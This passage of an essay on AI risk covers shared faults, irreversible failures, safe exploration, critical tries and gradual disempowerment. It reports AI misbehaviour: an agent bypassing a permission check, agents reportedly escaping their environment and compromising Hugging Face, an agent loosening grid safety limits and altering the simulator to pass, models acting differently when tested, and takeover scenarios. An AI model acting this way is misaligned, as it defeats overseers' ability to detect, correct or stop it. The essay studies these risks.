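Staged updating would have prevented most of the CrowdStrike crashes, but it could have made the PHP problem worse. The flaws were already on the servers, and attackers can find them by comparing the patched program with the old one, so websites waiting for a later stage would have been easier to attack. The maintainers therefore had to test the repair in private and then release it to everyone at once. This carried some of the same danger as CrowdStrike's file, because a serious mistake in those 10,000 lines could have broken a large part of the web in a day.

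### Why developers make the same choices

Organisations can share a fault even when each chooses sensibly. Suppose 1,000 companies can buy an AI system from either of two suppliers. The first supplier's system has a 1 per cent chance of failing everywhere this year, and the second's has a 1.5 per cent chance, independently of the first. Each company does best by choosing the first, and if they all do, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail together. If half chose the second, that chance would fall to 0.015 per cent, but no company wants to accept a higher risk of its own to make everyone else safer.

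AI developers have similar reasons to copy one another. They train on much of the same text from the internet, adopt methods that worked for their rivals and compete on the same tests. A developer may fall behind if it tries an unusual approach, but not if it makes the same mistake as everyone else. If one company shortens its safety testing to release sooner, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and the risk from all of them rises together. Even a good safety standard can lead many systems to fail together if every developer follows it and nobody looks for dangers it leaves out.

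### One patch for everyone

The main argument for shared systems is that people need to fix each flaw only once. A single group fixed PHP for most of the web. If websites had used a hundred languages, each with its own flaws, a hundred groups would have needed to find and fix them, and some languages might have had nobody to do it. More people also have a reason to inspect a system that everyone uses, although the PHP flaws remained for more than ten years despite this attention.

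Sharing a fault can reduce the chance of catastrophe when any single failure would be enough to cause one. In the earlier example, three companies each take a 1 per cent monthly risk of existential catastrophe, which gives a 30 per cent chance of one within a year if their risks are independent. If all three risks came from exactly the same fault, the chance would be about 11 per cent, the same as for one company. Variety protects people when the systems that survive can make up for those that fail, which is impossible if the first failure is an existential catastrophe.

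For less extreme failures, the choice depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If ten failed hospitals do ten times as much harm as one, a shared fault is no worse on average, and it is cheaper to repair. But hospitals can send patients to their neighbours only while the neighbours are still working, so ten simultaneous failures can do more than ten times the harm of one. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the average harm for the 1,000 deployments at the start of this section would be about 90 times greater with a shared fault than with independent ones.

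A patch also has to reach the systems that need it. When the PHP patch came out, operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but staff still had to manually repair many of the computers that had already crashed. About 99 per cent of the affected software was not back online until 29 July, ten days later.

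## Which failures leave no chance to repair?

The damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update was slow and expensive to repair, but it could be repaired. Other failures can spread faster than people can respond, or break the tools needed for the repair. A few cannot be repaired, no matter how long people work on them.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Many failures are hard to undo but can still be repaired. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves the trick as a reusable skill. The agent reuses the skill in later tasks, and a model trained on that work may learn it too. The fault can then survive in the new model even if the developer withdraws the agent. If the developer kept good records, it can still remove the fault by tracing everything that came from the agent and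 retraining the affected models.

Sometimes people know how to undo a failure but can't do it in time. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system read all its scans and stops training radiologists. If the system turns out to be unreliable, the hospital can start training radiologists again, but that takes years and its patients need their scans read this week. Banks, courts and government offices could become dependent on AI in the same way if the people who know how to do the work retire and nobody replaces them.

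Agents that support themselves financially might also be too hard to stop in time. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned of "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A developer can normally stop an agent by shutting down the servers it runs on. It could not do this to an agent that rents servers from other companies, and stopping the agent completely would require finding every copy. Axios also reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Those agents were still a long way from supporting themselves.

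A developer cannot undo publishing a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model. The developer can delete the file from its website, but not from the computers of everyone who downloaded it. It can publish a patched version, but nobody has to switch. Spreading dangerous knowledge is much the same. If a chatbot explained how to make a deadly virus and the instructions spread, no one could make the readers forget them.

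A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has good reason to offer the model through its own servers first. But the harm that follows a release may still be reversible, because people could respond with vaccines, better security or police work. Extinction would leave nobody to respond. A permanent loss of the power to change course would also rule out repair, even if everyone were still alive.

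### Harm that grows during the repair

Whether people can repair a failure in time depends on how quickly the harm grows. If the harm doubles every d days, after t days it is 2^(t/d) times its original size.

| The harm doubles every | After 5 days | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 32 times | 1,024 times | About a billion times |
| Week | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 20 times |
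| 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |

OpenAI took about five days to correct the sycophantic GPT-4o update. That is quick enough for a harm that doubles every month, but one that doubles every day would have grown 32-fold in that time. Faster correction helps most when harm grows rapidly. Cutting the correction time from ten days to five reduces the final harm by a factor of 32 if it doubles daily (first row), but by only about 11 per cent if it doubles monthly (last row). Making a harm that doubles daily ten times smaller at the outset only delays its growth to a given size by a little over three days.

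Responders also have limited capacity, so a short delay can make a failure impossible to repair. Suppose a rogue program starts as one copy, the number of copies doubles every day, and responders can delete 1,000 copies a day. If they start on day 9, they face 512 copies. These double to 1,024, the responders delete 1,000, and they can remove the rest the next day. If they start on day 10, they face 1,024 copies, which double to 2,048, and deleting 1,000 leaves 1,048. Unless they find a faster method, they fall further behind every day, and ten days later there are more than 25,000 copies.

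No harm keeps doubling forever, but the damage may become ruinous before the growth stops. A rogue program eventually runs out of computers to infect or money to rent more, and a false rumour runs out of people who might believe it.

### The update that silenced Viking 1

A failure can also be beyond repair because it disables the means of repairing it. NASA's Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars in July 1976, and engineers maintained it for six years by radioing instructions from Earth. By January 1982, three of its four batteries were losing capacity. Experts reviewed the problem that August and chose a new way to charge and discharge the batteries (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*). Engineers added the new method to the lander's instructions, and the lander stopped replying after one of the transmissions.

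NASA attributes the loss of the Viking 1 Mars lander to a faulty command sent on 11 November 1982. The usual explanation is that new battery software overwrote data the lander used to point its main antenna at Earth. One of the lander's two radio receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna, so any command to correct the antenna's direction had to arrive through the antenna itself, which was facing the wrong way.

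Engineers spent four months trying to turn on the transmitter, recharge the batteries and move the antenna. The lander also had a program that would start transmitting without a command from Earth, and JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that engineers would listen for it on 5 May. They never regained contact with the lander, whose antenna-pointing program would have been good until 1994.

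Updates had kept Viking 1 useful for years, and engineers could have used them to correct almost any other mistake in the battery software. They couldn't correct this one because it cut off the updates. The receiver failure had done little visible harm, but it left the lander with only one way to receive a correction.

To repair a failure, AI developers similarly need monitoring software to detect it, working access controls to stop the system, an older version to restore and staff who understand what went wrong. An agent that damages a customer's files may cause more immediate harm than one that quietly switches off part of its own monitoring. But the developer can restore the files, whereas without the monitoring it may not find out about the next failure until it is too late to repair.

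### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

An agent can't learn safely by trial and error alone in a world that contains traps, meaning states from which it can't get back to better ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, using a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and by then it is too late to change the outcome.

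Most research on reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other. Researchers call such an environment ergodic, which here means that no mistake is permanent. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) dropped this assumption and instead required the agent to remain able to return to its starting point. They call an exploration plan safe at level δ if, according to the agent's beliefs about the environment, it can return with probability at least δ when recalled at a random moment.

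An agent can be certain that there is a way out and still get stuck by choosing the wrong one. Suppose it has two equally likely maps of a valley. On one, the only way out is to the left, and on the other it is straight ahead. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works with high enough probability across all the maps the agent thinks possible. An AI developer could be in a similar position if it were sure that some patch would work but didn't know which, and had time to try only one.

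Deciding whether any safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. One practical method uses a stricter test that a computer can check. Every plan that passes is safe, given the agent's beliefs, but the method may reject some safe plans.

In one test of a safe exploration method, a simulated rover explored two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. With an ordinary exploration method, it soon got stuck in one. With the safe method set to a safety level of 98 per cent, it avoided getting stuck and learned more than twice as much about the terrain. At 70 per cent it learned about eleven times as much as with the ordinary method, and at 100 per cent it could not safely explore at all. When the rover planned its way home using only its average estimate of the terrain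 and ignored the uncertainty in that estimate, it did as badly as with the ordinary method. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents a later method that offers similar guarantees with less computation, but it has to start from a set of places already known to be safe.

Caution can make learning faster, because a stuck rover learns nothing. But a 98 per cent chance of getting home is a standard for rovers. If 35 rovers each had a 2 per cent chance of getting stuck, at least one would more likely than not be lost. The guarantee also depends on the agent's beliefs being roughly right, which is much easier to achieve for slopes on Mars, which satellites have measured, than for a new kind of AI system.

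### Agents that try everything

An agent could instead aim to do as well as possible eventually, whatever the world is like. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this aim is dangerous. They define an agent as asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected reward approaches the best available from its current situation. This definition allows for disasters, because an agent in a trap still qualifies if it does as well as any agent could in that trap.

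An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying every sequence of actions for as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. To prove this, suppose the agent tries some sequence a hundred times and then gives it up for good. There is a possible world identical to the real one so far, but in which the 101st try would bring the highest possible reward forever. In that world, the agent would fall short of the best available reward every time it passed up the chance, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

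If one of those sequences has at least probability ε of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, the formula for a constant hazard, which approaches zero as k grows. With probability 1, the agent is either eventually destroyed or eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have to lose a lot of freedom before it could no longer harm itself. The term is a little too strong, since an agent might lose one dangerous option and otherwise be fine.

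The theorem assumes that the real world never offers nearly perfect rewards forever, because an agent that found them could stop exploring. It also covers an unlimited future, so it does not specify when the disaster would happen. It applies only to agents that must eventually find the best option.

An agent that weighs benefits against drawbacks can also choose to stop exploring. In one example, a safe action gives half a point every time, while another has given nothing so far but might one day start giving a full point. After the second action fails at step 100, the agent thinks there is only a 1 in 103 chance that it will ever give a point, so it is no longer worth trying. The agent may be giving up twice the reward, and it will never find out because it has stopped trying. The theorem rules out a guarantee of both staying safe along the way and eventually finding the best technology.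 It does not predict that AI development will end in ruin, because no AI company tries everything.

### Asking for help

An agent can avoid some of these dangers by learning from someone who already knows about them. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets a mentor choose the action. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

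Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when an agent can avoid catastrophe without heavy computation by asking a mentor for help. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. They first proved that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of cases, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst situations, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

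Mistakes that are each unlikely to cause a catastrophe can together make one almost certain. This can happen when each group of situations has its own right answer, because what an agent learns in one group doesn't help it in another. Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 groups, and a wrong answer carries an average one-in-40,000 risk of catastrophe. If the agent asks its mentor about 1,000 groups and guesses in the others, it will be wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only about one in 77,000.

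The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and if an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. The agent can then follow its best guess about what the mentor would do, and ask the mentor when a situation is too unlike those in which it has seen the mentor take that action. As the agent faces more situations, the share in which it asks falls towards zero, and so does the amount by which its risk of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's.

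The 2025 paper goes further. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, in a world with unlimited possible situations, permanent mistakes and no chance to start again. The agent needs no prior knowledge of the world, but it has to see its situation completely and measure perfectly how similar two situations are. It may also need a great deal of help. The limit on the number of requests grows roughly as

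T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. If n is 10, and we ignore constants and logarithms, this allows about 530,000 requests in the first million steps. After a billion steps, the agent could still have asked for help 39 per cent of the time.

These results support having a doctor supervise an AI surgeon or a human driver ready to take over from a driverless car. They are less reassuring when a company releases a system unlike any before it. The company is then the learner, and it has no mentor who has been through such a release safely. Its own experts may recognise familiar dangers, but by assumption the learner does only about as well as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

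### Ruin without a single disaster

In all these models, the agent takes a wrong step at a particular moment. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly described existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes an accumulative path that has no such moment, because many smaller harms wear society down.

This path involves harms that people usually classify as social problems, such as false news, surveillance, manipulation, cyberattacks and lost jobs. These harms can make one another worse. For instance, if false reports have led people to distrust officials, a cyberattack on the water supply does more damage because fewer people follow the safety instructions. This is a good reason to examine the harms together, even though nobody can measure how close a society is to collapse. A regulator who examined each one separately could reasonably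 conclude that none threatens civilisation.

Even without a collapse, humanity could end up unable to change direction, though alive and perhaps even comfortable. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in 2025 that this could happen through "gradual disempowerment". In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over more of people's work, companies and states have less reason to care what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, for example, has more reason to please those companies than voters. The companies can then use their influence to weaken the rules that protect everyone else. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and each step can look sensible to the people who take it.

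AI might also make institutions worse at "noticing and correcting mistakes" (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026, *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*). The paper describes how people come to rely on a system because it usually works, while serious failures are too rare to keep them checking. Suppose an AI system makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 benefit decisions, and an official reviews 50 decisions a week. The official will review a mistaken decision about once every 20 weeks, and may well have stopped looking carefully by then. The office can still say that a human approves every decision, even if the official has neither the time nor the authority to overrule the system.

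Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework but no new data. They cite experiments in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations and explanations did not reliably help. This is decent evidence about individuals, but institutions can make up for individual carelessness with audits, appeals and second opinions. It is less clear whether institutions are losing the ability to correct themselves.

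### Do slow harms leave time to respond?

One objection is that people are best at fixing slow harms. A correction that takes five years is too slow for a harm that doubles every day but fast enough for one that takes 50 years to become serious. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. People can also change their minds about AI. A hospital that regrets relying on it can start training radiologists again, and voters can elect a government that limits its use.

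This is a strong reply to the idea that every gradual harm leads to ruin, but it works less well if the harm also slows repair. Suppose a society has 20 years before its dependence on AI becomes irreversible. If repair always takes five years, people can wait until year 15 to begin. But if each year of delay adds six months to the repair, because skilled people retire and the companies that benefit grow more powerful, they have to begin by year 10. By then the harm may still look mild, and many people will be enjoying the benefits.

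AI could also shorten the repair. It can teach skills an institution has lost, find faults people have missed for years, and help auditors search millions of decisions. Which effect is larger probably varies by institution and could change as AI takes on more of the work.

The harder disagreement is about whether people would still have the power to fix the problem once they noticed it. People have regained lost freedoms before, sometimes after decades of dictatorship. Strikes and protests could force change because rulers usually needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI could do most of that work, a strike would achieve much less, and people would depend on laws, ownership or control over the computers that run the AI. They would have to secure these while rulers still needed their cooperation.

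## What if the next AI system is very different from the ones already tried?

A developer that has patched hundreds of faults in a chatbot may still know little about a system that can run a laboratory or break into a bank. Engineers often find out how something new fails by letting it fail. They can't do this in a critical try, where failure would be ruinous and nobody could learn from it.

### The argument about critical tries

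Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put this problem near the top of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He argued that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.)

People have to learn about AI systems able to kill everyone by studying systems that can't, and what they learn has to hold for the dangerous systems too. The usual training methods don't avoid this problem because they penalize bad behavior after it happens, and no developers would be alive to penalize a system that had killed everyone.

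Yudkowsky doubted that lessons from earlier systems would hold for more capable ones. A more capable system has more options, so a fault may not appear in weaker systems, or may come back after a patch seemed to remove it. A system also has to be fairly clever to show some faults, such as pretending to share its makers' goals. If that fault appears about midway through the sequence of problems, roughly half the alignment problems of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will appear only after systems have begun to deceive.

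Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares trusting an AI system to trusting someone with money. Lending a person ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion. The person doesn't change or become cleverer when the sum is larger, but ten dollars isn't worth stealing. An AI system may likewise behave well while it is weak because it would gain nothing by misbehaving.

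He also complains that people keep taking him to mean experiments are useless. He had already accepted in his 2022 list that weaker systems can provide "all sorts of information". But he thinks this information won't be enough, because researchers understand so little of what goes on inside today's models.

### Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's examples are projects that failed even though their planners had learned a great deal. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer spacecraft in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines during the flight, and exploded when the spacecraft went to use its engine.

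NASA had flown earlier probes, understood the physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. But no ground test reproduced eleven months of slow leaking without gravity. NASA knew enough to get the spacecraft nearly to Mars, but not into orbit.

France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, using what it had learned from the First World War. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans came through faster than that in May 1940, and France surrendered about six weeks later.

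Yudkowsky uses this example against people who expect AI's gradual arrival to give them time to adjust. The German army also arrived one unit at a time, but France could not redesign its defences between arrivals. France could recover from some lost battles, but losing the war would leave it no chance to try again.

These examples show how preparation can fall short, but not how often it does, because Yudkowsky chose failures. Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Viking 1, which NASA later lost contact with after a software update, was the agency's first attempt to land on Mars, and it landed safely. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the moon landing as another success. He argues that people succeed at such first attempts by practising in safer conditions that are close enough to the real ones. For example, two months before the landing,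 the Apollo 10 crew flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface and came back.

Rehearsing is harder with AI than with rockets because an AI system may detect that it is being tested. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines a space capsule whose software has a setting that is 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. The setting affects many other parts of the program, and nobody can read the code. AI developers already have a mild version of this problem, since models can recognise many tests and sometimes behave differently in them.

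### How much carries over

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano expected to learn a lot. Researchers can create and study small versions of alignment failures. Developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually rise, so its good behaviour doesn't have to survive a sudden, drastic jump in ability. Earlier AI systems can also help, and Christiano expected that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they would greatly speed up alignment research too.

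Christiano also answered the worry about faults that appear after deception does. If developers fail to solve deception, they have already lost, so the later faults hardly matter. If they solve it, they can study the later faults in systems that no longer deceive them. But developers would have to know that they had solved deception, and a system that still deceived them would look much the same as one that didn't.

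He was worried about the outcome. He thought ordinary failures might not force companies to solve alignment in time, because they can probably build valuable products without solving it. He also expected AI to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it within years, or possibly months.

Both sides therefore want experiments, but they disagree about how much of what those experiments teach will apply to the next system. Suppose that system has ten faults, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin if nobody finds it. Without any lessons from earlier systems, the chance of ruin is about 65 per cent. If those systems reveal five of the faults in time to fix them, the chance falls to 41 per cent, and if they reveal nine, it falls to 10 per cent. In that last case the experiments were enormously valuable, but they weren't enough, because a 10 per cent chance of ruin remains.

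Several people made this point in comments on the 2026 essay. Sam Marks wrote that each level of capability carries some chance of a catastrophe that nobody can recover from. He thought preparation with weaker systems could lower that chance substantially, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it and how similar the systems are. Another commenter objected that the essay has no argument that would settle how much carries over from weaker systems. That seems fair, since examples about spacecraft can't settle it. But Christiano didn't argue for most of his disagreements either.

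There may also be more than one critical try. A commenter who cited wargames at the AI Futures Project expected several, because AI systems would design their successors and each new generation could go wrong. If the chance of success on each try is two in three, and the tries are independent, the chance of succeeding on two is 44 per cent. The commenter put the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if companies keep racing as they do now, but this was a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

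### Can people avoid a critical try?

Carlsmith points out that almost anything can count as a critical try, but a critical try is worrying only when failure is reasonably likely. For example, someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if it contains deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't.

Carlsmith focuses on the moment when people start to depend on what AI systems want, because the systems could take over if they tried. In the simplest case, a single system could take over alone. He thinks people should aim never to be in this situation, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one system.

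The rest of the world may need other powerful AI systems to stop one that tries to take over, and those systems might be able to take over together. People could make that harder by cutting off the channels the systems would use to coordinate. But if a war or some other crisis gave many systems an opportunity at once, they could also grab power separately, which is harder to prevent because they don't need to communicate. If the attempts came months apart, people would have more time to stop one before the next began.

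People may be able to turn some critical tries into ordinary ones by limiting what any AI system, or group of systems, could do if it misbehaved. This makes deploying AI a little less like launching a rocket, since NASA could not make a launch less final.

### How large recent steps have been

Researchers have argued about whether AI gains abilities suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must get all 30 steps of a task right to pass. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will pass about 0.1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it will pass 21 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 74 per cent.

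Someone who measured the individual steps would see steady progress and could predict the rise. But danger can depend on completing the whole task. If a cyberattack fails whenever one of its 30 steps fails, success really does go from practically impossible to likely while skill at each step improves gradually.

The clearest recent jump came on a test that the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* introduced in March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. At launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37 per cent, according to Particle News. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, was surprised that the next models had barely improved.

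| When | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The August figure comes from The Decoder and the September one from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figure comes from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize also tested OpenAI's models on an adapted setup that preserves their hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the adapted setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent.

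Changing the software around a model, with no new training, can matter as much as moving to a new generation of model. With low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent on the standard setup and 98.0 per cent on the adapted one. A developer that tests a model carefully before release may therefore not have tested it with the software that customers build a month later.

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might need many more moves than people, even when they solved a game. It found instead that once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" but not AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

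Other tests showed smaller gains between the same two models. Willison reports that the score on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, rose from 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The ExploitBench score rose from 78.5 per cent to the maximum of 100 per cent, so the real gain could be larger. Hacking ability is more relevant to ruinous harm than skill at games, so the ARC-AGI-3 scores probably exaggerate how much more dangerous the new model was.

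The length of the tasks AI systems can complete has also grown fairly steadily. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In 2025 it reported that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026, models often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more.

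So progress can look smooth on one measure and sudden on another. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model Inkling 2 Small as scoring 81.7 per cent on the older ARC-AGI-2 test in November 2026, not very far behind GPT-6.2's 95.8 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 2.55 per cent. Someone who had seen only the older scores would have thought the two models were much more alike than they were.

### When small steps help

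OpenAI's answer to the problem of critical tries is to take smaller steps. Suppose a step of size s in capability carries a chance of ruin of k × s^a. Here k sets the general level of risk, and a describes how quickly the risk grows with the size of the step. Covering a total distance D takes D/s steps, so while the total risk is small it is about

(D/s) × k × s^a = k × D × s^(a − 1)

In the table, the distance is 10 and k is 0.1 per cent.

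| a | One step of 10 | 10 steps of 1 | 100 steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Smaller steps reduce the total risk only if a is greater than 1, meaning that doubling the size of a step more than doubles its risk. If a is 1, step size doesn't affect the total risk, and if a is below 1, smaller steps increase it.

The value of a depends on how disasters happen. If a disaster requires two unpatched faults at once, a large release with ten new faults has 45 dangerous pairs. Splitting it into two releases with five faults each, and patching the first five before the second release, reduces the total to 20 pairs, so a is close to 2. But if a single fault is enough, ten faults are ten chances of disaster however the developer spreads them out, so a is 1. It could be even lower if any retraining, even for a tiny improvement, might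 upset a system's behaviour.

Each release also carries some risk that has nothing to do with the size of the step. For example, staff might switch off a safeguard by mistake. If this fixed risk is c, the total becomes

D × (c/s + k × s^(a − 1))

When a is greater than 1, the total risk is lowest at s^a = c/(k(a − 1)). Suppose a is 2, the fixed risk is one in 4,000 per release, and the best step size is 0.5. The developer then makes 20 releases, with a total risk of about 1 per cent. With steps of 0.1, the total rises to 2.6 per cent because the developer takes the fixed risk 100 times.

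These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *a* for AI. The model also assumes that developers can choose the size of each step, but they often discover what a system can do only after training it. A company that had planned a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol could have ended up with something like GPT-6 Astra.

Even when each step is small, an AI system's reason to misbehave can appear suddenly. Suppose a clerk handles slightly more money each week and would steal only if the sum reached $500,000. The clerk's record is perfect until then, so the theft comes without warning. Small steps still help, because the company loses about $500,000 instead of a billion and can learn from the loss. They would not help if the clerk waited for a sum large enough to bankrupt the company. Much of the case for small steps therefore depends on AI systems making their first serious attempts to misbehave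 while people can still stop them.

### Goals that are safe only for weak systems

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, the same goal can be harmless for a weak AI system and catastrophic for a strong one. They study goals that score a system only on the outcome of its actions. Designers can't write down everything people care about, so the system pursues an approximation.

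In one example, an AI agent maintains the software for a power grid and is scored on how few outages occur and whether the software passes safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes. A weak agent would struggle to get even one change accepted. The designers can correct the goal once they notice this problem, but there are too many possible problems to list in advance.

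To define catastrophe, they compare two robots. One has an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and pursues a random goal, so it may rearrange the world into something terrible for people. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold v, somewhere between these two. To stay above the threshold on average, a goal must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

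(1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here b is slightly above the average value to people of what the second robot brings about, and p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. The part in square brackets grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. Most specific outcomes turn out to be impossible, so designers also need roughly 1/p backups.

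If v is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or less than 300 megabytes, which developers could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far higher, because describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and there could be millions or billions of outcomes to describe.

Their first theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem assumes that the system generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. People's values are more regular than that. For example, someone who knows that killing everyone is bad doesn't need to learn this separately for each way of doing it. The theorem is more worrying if an AI system generalises well in familiar situations but badly when it searches for unusual ways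 to raise its score.

A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns systems that pursue a goal less forcefully. Under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want is enough for some goal to produce better results than the useless robot, as long as the system doesn't push too hard. A developer could therefore see results improve as its systems become more capable, and have good reason to continue, until further capability made the results catastrophic. The theorem proves that a safe and useful level exists but doesn't show how to find it. Developers already hold systems back in similar ways, for instance by stopping training early or keeping a model close to the version they started from.

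All this applies to a goal that designers fix before the system learns about the world. Iterative deployment lets them change the goal, and Marklund and colleagues expect that to help, because designers can respond to what the system does and the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent catastrophe. Christiano had a similar hope in 2022. He doubted that any reward function would be safe for an arbitrarily capable AI to maximise as hard as it could, and was most optimistic about training in which the reward function improves along with the system. People would have to make the correction before the system found a catastrophic way to raise its score, and while they could still change its goal.

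## Does fixing the faults that are seen remove the dangerous ones?

People can correct a system's goal only after they notice that something is wrong with it. Correcting the faults they notice often makes the system better, but it can also teach the system to stop showing a fault it still has. The system's record then improves even though the danger remains.

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that people will probably survive if trial and error works for AI alignment, so anyone worried about extinction should study the cases where it doesn't. Two well-known cases are a sudden jump in capability and a system that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. The essay is mostly about more ordinary failures that involve neither.

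### Corrections that hide a fault

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the money is to stop the software from reporting errors. The dashboard then looks better, but customers have the same problems as before, and nobody fixes those problems because nobody sees them.

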